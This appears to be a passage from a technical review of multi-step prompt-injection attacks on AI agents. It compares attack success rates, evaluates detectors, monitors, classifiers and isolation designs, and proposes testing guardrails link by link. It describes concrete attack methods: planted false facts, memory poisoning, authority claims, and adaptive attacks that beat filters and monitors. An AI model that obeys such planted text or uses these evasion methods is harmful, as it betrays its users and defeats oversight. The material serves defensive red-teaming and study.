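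| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Competition scenarios with GPT-Red as attacker (Wallace and colleagues) | Below 4% of attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Office tasks (PromptArmor) | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection (Cross) | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Office tasks (PromptArmor) | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario (Digital Applied) | 0.41% |
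| Claude Fable 5.2 | Office tasks (PromptArmor) | 10.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Office tasks (PromptArmor) | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Office tasks (PromptArmor) | 2.4% |

None of these figures is a success rate for chains. GPT-Red could edit only one tool response or a set of files in each attack, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it had less training on multi-turn attacks. PromptArmor says it starts from real "attack chains", but publishes one overall rate per model and does not separate divided attacks from single payloads. Its "long-horizon" tasks are long jobs done for the user, which an attacker might still hijack with one planted text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes its multi-turn evaluation among the jailbreak tests and covers prompt injection in a separate section.

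Newer models may still be vulnerable to chains. A review of Anthropic's September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports improved resistance to indirect injection but a relative weakness against claims of authorisation that the model cannot verify. Chains often depend on such claims, like the false official policy in the AgentLAB example with the two reference codes.

AgentLAB's results for older models show that a model that resists single payloads may still be vulnerable to chains. Single payloads succeeded in 0% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.1% on GPT-5.1. Chains also never succeeded on Claude, but they succeeded on GPT-5.1 in more than a fifth of cases. A current model with a single-payload rate of 2% or 3% could resemble either one, and a team would have to run the chains to find out which.

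## Do guardrails checked only on single payloads stop chains?

Guardrails checked only on single payloads sometimes stop chains, but a team can't predict from a good single-payload score which chains a guardrail will stop. In AgentLAB, a detector that reads one tool result at a time stopped most task-injection chains but did little against poisoned memory. The difference probably depends on how much each planted text looks like an instruction. Checks that follow a whole run, and designs that keep untrusted text away from the agent, should work better against texts that look less like instructions. But most tests so far used single payloads or malicious users, so it is still uncertain how well these defences work against chains of planted text.

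### Why a check on one item can miss a chain

Many filters examine one prompt, tool result or reply at a time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that this works only if harmful intent is visible in a single prompt or response, and that an agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look harmless.

In the team lunch example, a detector that blocked either planted remark would also block a lot of ordinary text. Better training would not help much, because the evidence of an attack lies in how the two remarks combine.

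Some planted texts contain no instructions. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* describes a user who asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's email address, finds a false one, and sends the money to the attacker, using only the tool the user wanted it to use. The paper also proposes showing each tool result to a language model and treating the result as safe if the model does not call a tool in response. That check should catch a direct order to send mail, but a false address or a remark about office habits would probably pass.

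Memory creates another gap. A filter that scans only web pages and emails misses a planted preference when the agent retrieves it from its own memory. A filter that also scanned memory would find a short note about the user. It could recognise the danger only with information that the note came from a stranger, so the memory system has to record where each note came from.

### AgentLAB's defence experiment

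Jiang and colleagues tested four defences designed for attacks that make their whole request at once. They used two of these, repeated prompts and the DeBERTa detector, against planted text. Repeated prompts restates the user's request in every round, and the DeBERTa detector scans the text that tools return. The success rates without defences come from the main experiment.

Each cell below gives the attack success rate in percent with no defence, with repeated prompts and with the detector, in that order.

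| Model | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 93.1 / 95.1 / 6.9 | 92.2 / 69.0 / 25.3 | 48.0 / 32.4 / 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 86.8 / 68.1 / 35.4 | 67.4 / 37.9 / 19.8 | 34.6 / 24.3 / 30.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 / 66.7 / 12.7 | 79.2 / 51.7 / 13.3 | 63.3 / 56.8 / 31.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5 / 20.8 / 2.8 | 73.7 / 31.0 / 7.8 | 51.3 / 27.0 / 38.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1 / 31.9 / 13.8 | 15.8 / 10.3 / 15.8 | 67.3 / 43.2 / 55.1 |
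| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 5.3 / 0 / 5.3 | 38.8 / 8.1 / 32.7 |
| Average | 54 / 47 / 12 | 56 / 33 / 15 | 51 / 32 / 38 |

The detector worked well against two of the three kinds of chain. On Qwen-3, it cut the success rate of task injection from 93.1% to 6.9%, but that of memory poisoning only from 48.0% to 41.2%. It halved the success rate of memory poisoning only on GPT-4o.

The detector may have stopped so many chains, despite reading one result at a time, because many of the planted texts were not mild. Some of the task-injection and drifting texts gave direct orders, whereas a judge had screened the memory texts for how innocent they looked. The wording of the pieces therefore seems to have mattered more than their number. The experiment can't prove this, because the attack types also differed in other ways. For example, the detector may never have scanned the false preferences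 when they came back from memory.

Repeated prompts reduced memory poisoning more than the detector did on five of the six models. They also helped against drifting but did little against task injection. On Qwen-3, task injection succeeded slightly more often with repeated prompts, but the difference is about three cases in 144 and could easily be chance. A reminder of the user's request gives the agent something to compare its current aim against. Task injection adds to the user's task without replacing it, so the reminder may not expose a conflict.

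Using repeated prompts as a defence cut the success rate of task injection by 11 percentage points on Gemini 3 Flash, from 43.1% to 31.9%, and by 19 points on Llama 3.1. Jiang and colleagues' description of the defence as effective on Gemini and much less effective on other models is therefore misleading.

They used the other two defences against malicious users. A self-reminder adds a passage about safety to the agent's standing instructions, and Llama Guard screens the user's prompts. The cells below give the success rate with no defence, with the self-reminder and with Llama Guard.

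| Model | Tool chaining | Intent hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96.3 / 81.5 / 48.2 | 78.1 / 41.4 / 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 90.4 / 76.0 / 66.5 | 53.3 / 24.1 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.1 / 82.4 / 64.7 | 74.0 / 39.3 / 71.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6 / 75.7 / 48.6 | 59.8 / 20.7 / 55.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9 / 61.2 / 49.0 | 46.2 / 10.3 / 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3 / 57.9 / 46.7 | 27.2 / 6.9 / 24.7 |
| Average | 91 / 72 / 54 | 56 / 24 / 53 |

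The self-reminder more than halved the success of intent hijacking, but Llama Guard hardly affected it. Against tool chaining, Llama Guard did better than the self-reminder on every model. This is surprising, since tool chaining is supposed to consist of harmless-looking requests, which should be hard for a prompt classifier to detect. These results are another case in which a defence worked against one multi-turn attack and failed against another, though they don't show how well either defence would work against planted text.

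Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for one-shot attacks are hard to adapt to long ones, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that success depends on the type of attack. They did not test the defences against their single payload, so the experiment cannot show how much protection a defence loses when the attacker switches to a chain.

### Does protection carry over from single payloads?

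*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* allows a rough version of the missing comparison. It tested a DeBERTa detector and prompt repetition against single payloads on AgentDojo, including the "important messages" payload that AgentLAB used for its one-shot test. The models and tasks differed from AgentLAB's, and the detectors may have too, so it is safer to compare each defence's proportional reduction in successful attacks than the success rates themselves.

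The detector removed 76% to 84% of the successful single payloads on three models. In AgentLAB, it removed 59% to 93% of the successful task-injection chains on the five models where any had worked, so its protection seems to have carried over fairly well. Repeated prompts removed 43% to 47% of the successful single payloads, but at most 26% of the successful chains. A team that had tested both defences only on single payloads would therefore have overestimated how well repeated prompts stop chains.

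The detector also disrupted ordinary work. With no attack under way, an agent based on qwen3-32b completed 83.51% of its users' tasks without the detector and 37.11% with it. Jiang and colleagues do not report how their defences affected ordinary tasks, which matters because a detector that discarded half of everything the agent read would stop many attacks but be useless in practice.

Training can also protect an agent against one kind of attack more than another. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against an attacker that could plant text several times in one run and revise each text after seeing how the agent had reacted. This changes the model rather than adding a guardrail. The attacker's success rate fell from 41.3% to 0.2% on the researchers' own test of 1,187 cases, but only from 37.4% to 14.1% on AgentLAB's task injection.

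That improvement is useful but much smaller than the one on their own test. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the agent ignores the first planted text, so the attacker writes a better one for a later tool result. The second text is another try at the same goal and doesn't depend on the first having worked. In AgentLAB's chains, the agent must accept one text before it reaches the next. Practice against repeated attempts may therefore only partly prepare an agent for a chain.

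### How splitting an attack changes detection

Simple arithmetic shows when splitting helps the attacker. The figures in this part are illustrative and assume that a filter checks each text separately, that one alarm stops the attack, and that the checks are independent.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of overt payloads but only 15% of mild fragments. A chain of five mild fragments escapes if the filter misses all five, which happens 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44), so the filter catches the chain 56% of the time. A team that knew only the 95% figure would overestimate its protection against chains.

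But each extra piece also gives the defender another chance to find the attack.

| Number of pieces | Chain caught if the filter catches 5% of pieces | 15% of pieces | 45% of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 28% | 70% |
| 5 | 23% | 56% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | over 99% |

If the filter catches 45% of the pieces, it stops a five-piece chain as often as it stops the single overt payload. The attacker gains from splitting only when the pieces look much more ordinary than the whole. Splitting one overt instruction into five overt instructions makes detection more likely. This fits AgentLAB's results, where the detector did well against chains that included overt instructions.

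Real checks are not independent. One person usually writes all the fragments in a similar style, so a filter that misses the first is more likely to miss the others. In the extreme case, where the filter catches either all five fragments or none, it would catch the chain only 15% of the time.

Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results, a harmless run with 40 results has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). To keep false alarms to 5% of such runs, the filter could flag only about 0.13% of harmless results. A more sensitive filter would catch more mild fragments, but it would also flag more ordinary text because the two look similar.

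Most runs contain no attack, which makes the alarms harder to use. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains the five-fragment chain. The filter would falsely flag about 330 of the other runs, and it would catch the chain only a little more than half the time. Reviewers would have to check about 600 flagged runs for each real attack they found.

The detector's false-alarm rate on AgentDojo was probably much higher than 1%. Wen and colleagues report that about half of AgentDojo's tasks need three tool calls or fewer, and a 1% rate would disrupt only about 3% of three-call tasks. But with the detector, the qwen3-32b agent failed more than half of the tasks it could otherwise have completed. A guardrail with that many false alarms would be even harder to use on long jobs.

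### Asking the agent to judge the whole conversation

A defence could instead consider the steps together. In the STAC experiments, Li and colleagues did this by changing the agent's standing instructions. Under their harm-benefit prompt, the agent must review the complete conversation before each tool call and list who could be affected and the possible harms and benefits. It must weigh these by severity and likelihood, and refuse if the harms outweigh the benefits. In the ZIP file example, the agent should detect that one archive holds the last copy of an important document.

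The researchers compared this prompt with four other defences on all 483 STAC cases, using a GPT-4.1 agent and the same three-turn limit.

| Defence | Attack success after one turn | After up to three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Special characters that mark the user's text | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| A list of ten failures to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| A summary of the user's overall intent | 79.3% | 87.0% |
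| Harm-benefit prompt | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The harm-benefit prompt had the largest effect at first, lowering the attack success rate by 28.8 percentage points, but after three turns the reduction was only 6.7 points. Of the attacks that the agent resisted on the first turn, 68% succeeded by the third. A test that allowed only one attempt would have made this defence look far more effective than it was.

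ToolShield worked better. It turns records of earlier attacks into safety guidelines and adds them to the agent's instructions. When the agent resisted an attack on the first turn, the attack succeeded later in only 30% of cases. But the guidelines came from attacks in the same environments as the test, so a team that wants similar results would probably have to attack its own agent first. Even with ToolShield, attacks succeeded more than three-quarters of the time.

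Li and colleagues tried the four prompts other than ToolShield on three more models, where the final success rates ranged from 74.3% to 92.5%. The harm-benefit prompt had a weaker first-turn effect on these models, and they suggest that it may need a model that reasons well. The results after three turns don't fit that explanation, because the prompt had lowered the success rate by 13.7 points on Qwen3-32B, 11.0 on Mistral-Small and 7.7 on Llama 3.3, compared with 6.7 on GPT-4.1.

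They also gave the attacker the exact wording of the defence, with instructions to get around it. The attacker then did 7 to 10 points worse. It used tricks such as hypothetical or academic framing instead of continuing the conversation naturally, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. The automated attacker used the information badly, so this result doesn't show that teams can safely publish their defences. A more skilful attacker could have read the prompt and kept to the original approach whenever that worked better.

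These defences are easy to install because they change only the instructions, although the agent has to write a short analysis before every tool call. The experiment measured only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the prompts would make an agent refuse harmless work. It also doesn't show how well they would work against planted text, because the attacker was always the user. In an indirect chain, the user's own messages are innocent, so an agent that summarises the user's intent would find nothing wrong with it.

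### Monitors that read the run

A separate monitor can examine the agent's steps without relying on the agent to judge itself. In an example from *StepGuard* (2026), an agent reads a tweet with planted instructions and then changes a network's configuration. The monitor flags the configuration change but not the tweet. This could help against chains, because the harmful action may be obvious even when each planted text is mild.

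A monitor can still miss harms that it doesn't check for. In another example, *StepGuard* failed to flag an agent that submitted academic work under someone else's name. The monitor found no injection, data leak or direct damage to a system, and missed the false identity.

*SkillHarm* (2026) measured how often such a monitor interferes with runs in which an attack has not succeeded. The attacks used skills, which are reusable instructions and files that an agent loads for particular tasks. Before each action, the monitor, a language model, read the user's task, the skill files and the run so far, and decided whether to block it. The test used 200 runs with two types of attack.

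| Monitor | Successful attacks missed | Other runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% and 12% | 42% and 40% |
| Sonnet 5 | 36% and 44% | 26% and 14% |

GPT-5.6 Terra caught most of the successful attacks but blocked about two-fifths of the other runs. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of those but missed many more attacks. These figures for blocked runs may overstate false alarms, because they cover every run in which the attack did not succeed. If some of those runs contained an attempted attack, the monitor may have been right to block them. Even so, reading the whole run did not remove the trade-off between missed attacks and interrupted work.

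Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, report a much better balance. They first attacked an agent automatically and kept records of the runs in which it had gone furthest towards the attacker's goal. Their monitor, TrajGuard, uses these records as examples. It consists of two checks, each a language model that gives a risk score from 0 to 1:

content risk = f(user's task, tool result, attack records)

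action risk = f(user's task, recent history, proposed action, attack records)

The first check runs before the agent reads a tool result, and the second runs before the agent carries out an action. A score of 0.75 or more stops the run. A score of at least 0.35 but below 0.75 adds a warning to the record but lets the run continue.

On AgentDojo tasks, TrajGuard reduced the success rate of the researchers' own attack from 41.8% to 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 54.0% to 52.7%. An injection detector reduced the attack's success rate to 6.4%, but the agent then completed only 27.8% of its tasks. With repeated prompts, the attack still succeeded 31.9% of the time.

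The small loss in completed tasks is encouraging, but the test does not show that TrajGuard stops chains, because each attacker had only one place to plant text. In the published example, the planted text contains a claim to override the user's instructions, the tools to call, and the website that should receive the stolen messages, so checking it alone could reveal the whole attack. Zhu and Yang leave attacks with several planted texts to future work.

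TrajGuard's two formulas suggest that its content check would struggle with mild fragments, as any check on a single item does, because it doesn't include the history of the run. The action check does include recent history, so it could detect that the agent was about to email a stranger during a calendar task. But it would have to do this without the overt instructions that made the tested attacks easy to recognise. The records might also help less, because they came from attacks with a single planted text.

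TrajGuard also needs extra computation. It can add two model calls to every tool call. In the main test, the monitoring model had about 9 billion parameters, while the agent had 4 billion. *CausalArmor* (2026) warns that defences that make several compute-heavy model calls every turn can greatly slow an agent even when nobody is attacking it.

### Classifiers for long conversations

A smaller, specialised model can process a long conversation with less compute. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) describe one they developed at Zscaler. It first summarises each message separately as numbers. A second part compares these summaries and can also refer back to individual words in any message. The model can therefore detect, for example, a gradual shift from chemistry lessons to making a weapon.

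Processing each message separately takes much less computation than processing the whole conversation at once. A standard transformer compares every token with every other token, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each would require about 37.7 million comparisons per layer if processed all at once. Processing one message at a time would require about 1.6 million, plus a smaller number to connect the messages.

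On 14,038 conversations, the classifier caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When the researchers replaced the second part of their model, which connects the messages, with a simple average of the summaries, the model caught 75.6% and wrongly flagged 4.6%. This is good evidence that the relations between messages contain useful information.

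About 42% of the test conversations were jailbreaks, a much larger share than most services would see. If the share were 1%, only about a quarter of the classifier's alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

The classifier would also need major changes before it could protect an agent from planted text. Hu and colleagues trained and tested it on conversations between a user and an assistant, with no separate category for tool results. It reads at most 256 tokens of each message, so it would miss anything an attacker planted beyond that point in a web page. It also keeps only the latest 24 messages. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, so the classifier might drop the first planted text long before the agent takes the harmful action.

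### Keeping untrusted text away from the agent

Isolation designs try to limit what an attacker's text can reach, whether or not a detector recognises it. In AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, the main agent never reads a raw tool result. Before each tool call, it writes a short form listing the information it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool result, fills in the form and returns it. The program then discards the worker's context, including any planted text that was not copied into the form.

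The worker can call other tools to find missing information. If such a call could change something outside the agent, such as by sending an email, a validator (another language model) first checks whether the call fits the user's request. The validator receives the request and a list of earlier calls, but no raw tool results, so planted text cannot directly influence it. If the validator rejects the call, the system removes instruction-like passages from the tool result and lets the worker try again a limited number of times.

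Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with other designs on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini. Progent applies a permission policy to each tool call. DRIFT checks calls against a plan but can allow changes to the plan. CaMeL sends untrusted content to a second model that cannot use tools.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.66% | 63.54% | 0.82 million |
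| Progent | 7.17% | 63.42% | 2.60 million |
| DRIFT | 1.29% | 58.48% | 2.37 million |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.97% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% | 3.25 million |

AgentSys stopped nearly all the attacks without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed, but it used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent. CaMeL stopped every attack but failed more than half of the ordinary tasks. Another strict design, IsolateGPT, also stopped every attack but completed only 6.25% of the tasks.

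Isolation accounted for most of AgentSys's protection. Attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time with isolation alone, and 8.62% of the time with the validator and the cleaning step but no isolation. The validator and the cleaning step were still worth having, because with isolation alone AgentSys completed only 56.10% of the ordinary tasks.

Attackers who know the design can target the format of the worker's reply. Wen and colleagues planted text that told the worker to add an extra entry, which raised the attack success rate to 1.43%. An automated attacker that revised its text after each failure reached 2.06% overall and 6.94% on banking tasks. The researchers describe the returned values as "schema-validated", but in their detailed account the main agent checks only that the reply is valid JSON, so an extra entry could get through.

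These tests used single payloads, but the design should also block some chains. In the budget-review example, the main agent might ask only for the start and end times of Thursday's meetings. The worker would then leave out the note about an email with further arrangements, and the main agent would have no reason to look for that email. The protection would be weaker if the form also had a field for each meeting's title, because the outsider could put the note there. The validator wouldn't help, because it checks the workers' calls but not the main agent's.

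Isolation is also much less useful when the attacker plants a false fact in the information the agent needs. In the refund attack by Liu and colleagues, the false summary claimed that an earlier payment had bounced. An agent reconciling refunds would naturally ask whether each payment had arrived, so the worker could return the false claim as its answer. The same is true of the doctor's email address. To stop the second refund, a team would need a rule about the payment itself, such as requiring human approval before the agent refunds the same order twice.

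## How should guardrails be tested against chains?

A security team should test a guardrail on each link of a chain separately, run a few complete chains as a check, and record how often the guardrail stops harmless work. Passing a test on single payloads shows only that the agent and its guardrail resisted those texts, in the place they were planted, during the user tasks tested, and for the number of attempts made. It is weak evidence that they would resist a reworded payload, and even weaker evidence that they would resist texts that depend on one another.

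### What happened when attackers adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In their developers' tests, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt their texts to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four detectors, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive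 attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

These attackers had unusual advantages, because Nasr and colleagues assumed a large supply of computing power and gave them each detector's confidence score after every try. The study therefore shows that the defences can fail, but it doesn't show how much work a criminal would need to beat them. It also doesn't measure how the defences would handle a chain, because the injections it describes are single optimised texts.

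On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants succeeded in every case. The human result combines the attempts of more than 500 people, so it doesn't mean that one human tester would beat the search.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main finding with a much weaker attacker, which learned only whether a text had worked and had six rounds to improve it. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but the revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against DataFilter, which cleans tool results before the agent reads them, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. The rise was smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, where the success rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6%.

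Designs that restrict the agent's actions held up better. Attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded no more than 11% of the time on any kind of user task. (ROPE allows a sensitive value in a tool call, such as a payment recipient, only if it can trace the value back to the user.)

The experiment also shows why a team needs to also run the attack without the guardrail. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, so even a guardrail that did nothing would have looked excellent on that model.

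The wording of the user's request mattered too. Some requests fully specify the action, while others leave the choice of action to outside content, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded on 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open ones. Ma and colleagues explain that when the user leaves the action open, an attacker can write the injection as ordinary data, which a filter for instruction-like text will miss. Chains also rely on ordinary-looking text, so a test that uses only fully specified requests will probably make a guardrail look stronger than it is.

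### How many kinds of attack does a test cover?

A success rate measures how often attacks work, but not how many different kinds of attack the tester tried. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) addresses this with PIAtlas, which classifies injections by how the attacker constructs the text. It has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. In each class, the attacker changes one thing about the text but keeps the underlying request the same.

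The table gives the share of attack templates in each class. It covers 4,663 templates from public benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by live defences. One template can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by adding a step to the user's task | 99% | 99% |
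| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example with a fake tool result | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text, for example by encoding it | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as a claim of authority | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a fictional world | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

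Apart from plain instructions, the benchmarks contain little of what the contestants used most. AgentDojo covers four of the six classes and InjecAgent only two, so a guardrail tested on either one remains untested against some classes. The contest figures count attempts against a defended system, whether or not they worked, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another contest achieved their goal.

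Missing one class can matter a lot, because an attacker needs only one that works. If R is the share of scenarios in which an agent survives the best attack from a given class, then

lowest R among the tested classes ≥ lowest R among all classes

The two sides are equal only if the test includes a class on which the agent is weakest. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) illustrates this with Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. After 150 attempts, the model had resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one form of structural spoofing, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker could also have used that method, but evidently hadn't explored it fully.

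### AutoPI's sweep

AutoPI is an automated attacker that uses PIAtlas as a checklist. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for every sub-technique in turn. If an injection fails, the model diagnoses the failure in a separate call, and the attacker tries up to three variants of the same sub-technique. It stops at the first success. Afterwards, separate model calls label the successful injections with the attacker's identity hidden, and Damianakis and Psounis count how many techniques worked at least once.

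AutoPI was tested on AgentDojo against the open model Qwen3.6-35B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. AutoPI's full sweep was compared with a strategy that only revises AgentDojo's own payload, and with Climbing the Hill, an attacker that its developers trained in advance.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken, Qwen | Techniques that worked, Qwen | Scenarios broken, Haiku | Techniques that worked, Haiku |
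|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed payload | 10.4% | 5 of 34 | 4.1% | 5 of 34 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 6.2% | 9 of 34 |
| AutoPI, revising the fixed payload | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | 6.2% | 5 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 5.2% | 7 of 34 |

The attacker with the highest success rate on Qwen used a narrow range of methods. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. A team that strengthened its guardrail against those attacks could stop most of them and remain vulnerable to the ten or so techniques that only a broader search would find.

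Against Haiku, AutoPI's full sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios and Climbing the Hill broke 5. Haiku's resistance is impressive, since AutoPI had up to 529 attempts at each scenario and knew the user's request. But there were too few successes to rank the attackers reliably or show which techniques Haiku is most vulnerable to.

The sweep takes little compute. Including training, one attempt used about 0.6 GPU-seconds on Qwen, compared with 2.9 for AutoDojo's attacker and at least 4.7 for Climbing the Hill. The full sweep of AgentDojo took about 305,400 attempts and 96 GPU-hours, including idle time. A team whose agent uses a hosted model would also pay for every call to it.

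Damianakis and Psounis also replayed successful injections, unchanged, against three defences around the Qwen agent. The injections succeeded again 7.7% of the time with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. These are minimum figures, because AutoPI did not revise the texts for each defence.

### Why technique coverage is not chain coverage

AutoPI specifies one sub-technique per injection and leaves combinations to later work. Even a version that combined techniques might not test chains, because it could put all the techniques in one text. AutoPI also tells the model to state the attacker's goal directly in each injection, so it would never produce a remark like the one in the team lunch example, which only points to a document with group menus.

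PIAtlas has the same limit by design. Its classification excludes an attack's delivery, which includes the order of turns, and labels each turn of a multi-turn attack separately. Damianakis and Psounis also examined thirteen published incidents and found that the decisive trick in many was the delivery rather than the wording. A guardrail could therefore resist all 34 techniques in PIAtlas and still fail when two mild texts arrive in the right order.

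A comparable measure for chains would count routes, the sequences of places through which an outsider could lead the agent to a harmful action. The number grows quickly. An agent with eight places where outsiders can write has 56 ordered pairs of places and 336 ordered sets of three. If the text at each of the three places could belong to any of the six classes, the sets of three would give 72,576 combinations (336 × 6³).

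Running each combination once in a simulation would take only about 12 GPU-hours if each attempt used as much compute as AutoPI's. Running them all manually on a live service would take 100 to 150 days without a break, at the two to three minutes Guy needed per run. Most teams will therefore have to choose a few routes and say which ones they left out.

### Choosing the routes

A team can begin by listing every place where an outsider could put text in front of the agent. A useful starting point is Damianakis and Psounis's summary of the sources that AI developers say should have no authority over a model. The summary includes tool results, retrieved documents, web pages, messages from other agents, automatically saved memories, uploaded files and text quoted in the user's message. It also includes tool descriptions from outside servers, which a team might overlook because they look like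 part of the agent's setup.

For each place, the team should note what an outsider needs to write there. An email address is enough to send an invitation, but changing a shared document may require an account. The team should also note where the text in each place could lead the agent next. A reasonable first selection is two or three routes that end in a payment, an outgoing message or a deletion.

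The next step is to run the user's tasks several times without an attack, with and without the guardrail. These runs show what the agent normally reads and how often the guardrail interrupts it. They should include some open requests, given the difference Ma and colleagues found.

It also helps to check that the agent can do what the attacker wants, as in the MUZZLE tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that AgentDojo can check this by running each attack goal as an ordinary user request.

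### Testing one link at a time

When a tester runs a complete chain, a failure at the first link leaves the later links untested. The tester can avoid this by starting the agent partway through, in a state where the earlier links have already worked. Security testers use a similar approach called assumed breach, in which they start inside a system without having to break in first.

Two papers describe ways to do this for agents. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) introduces "threat snapshots", which record the agent's state at the moment of an attack, including the full context its model would receive. The tester adds the hostile text to that context and examines the model's next response. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) builds on the idea by specifying where the hostile text enters and where the tester measures its effect. To isolate one weakness, the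 tester supplies a malicious document as if the agent's search had already found it.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* tests only single steps but says its method also applies to multi-turn attacks. A team can extend the method to a chain by making one snapshot for each link. In the budget-review example, the first snapshot would begin with the invitation in the calendar, the second after the agent had decided to search the mailbox, and the third with the outsider's email already in the context.

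Suppose a team runs each link 30 times with the guardrail and 30 times without it. The figures here are invented.

| Link | Worked without the guardrail | Worked with the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the invitation and searches for the email | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| The search returns the email and the agent reads it | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| The agent sends the message | 15 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

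Multiplying the rates gives an estimated whole-chain success rate of 4% without the guardrail (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5) and 3.2% with it (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4). If the team had run only the complete chain, 30 times with the guardrail on, it would have had a 38% chance of seeing no successes (0.968³⁰). It might then have credited the guardrail, even though the chain failed mainly because the agent rarely searched the mailbox.

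A team can also use the separate results to estimate the effect of a better attack. If an invitation made the agent search half the time, the chain's success rate would rise to 16% even with the guardrail on, so the team would know to strengthen the check on outgoing messages.

This method shows what could follow a successful entry, but not how likely entry is. In the example, the last link works 40% of the time, but it would be wrong to report 40% as the success rate of the whole attack. The 91.2% success rate in the STAC tests has the same limit.

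The estimate also depends on realistic starting states. An agent that has chosen to follow the invitation may have written down a reason, which can make it more willing to send the message later. A history written by the tester may leave that reason out. Saving the state from a real run in which the earlier link in the chain worked is safer, even if getting one takes many tries.

Some guardrails keep their own record of a run, such as a monitor that compares each action with earlier observations. The tester has to pass those observations through the monitor before starting the test. Otherwise the monitor will have less evidence than it would in normal use, and the test will be unfairly hard.

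Teams also benefit from a set of runs in which the guardrail records alarms without stopping the agent. If it blocks the invitation in every run, the team won't learn whether it would catch the email. The recording runs show whether the guardrail flags each link in the chain, and a second set with blocking switched on shows what it prevents.

### Complete chains, later sessions and repeat tests

After testing the links separately, the team should run each chosen chain from beginning to end, perhaps 20 times, to check the success rate estimated from the links. If the estimate is 3% but the complete chain works in 5 of 20 runs, something about the starting states was probably wrong.

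Complete runs should also include any step where a person approves an action. Microsoft advises building the approval message from the actual tool calls rather than the agent's description of them, because a misled agent may describe a harmful action as routine. A team can test these messages by showing examples from attacked and clean runs to people who don't know which is which.

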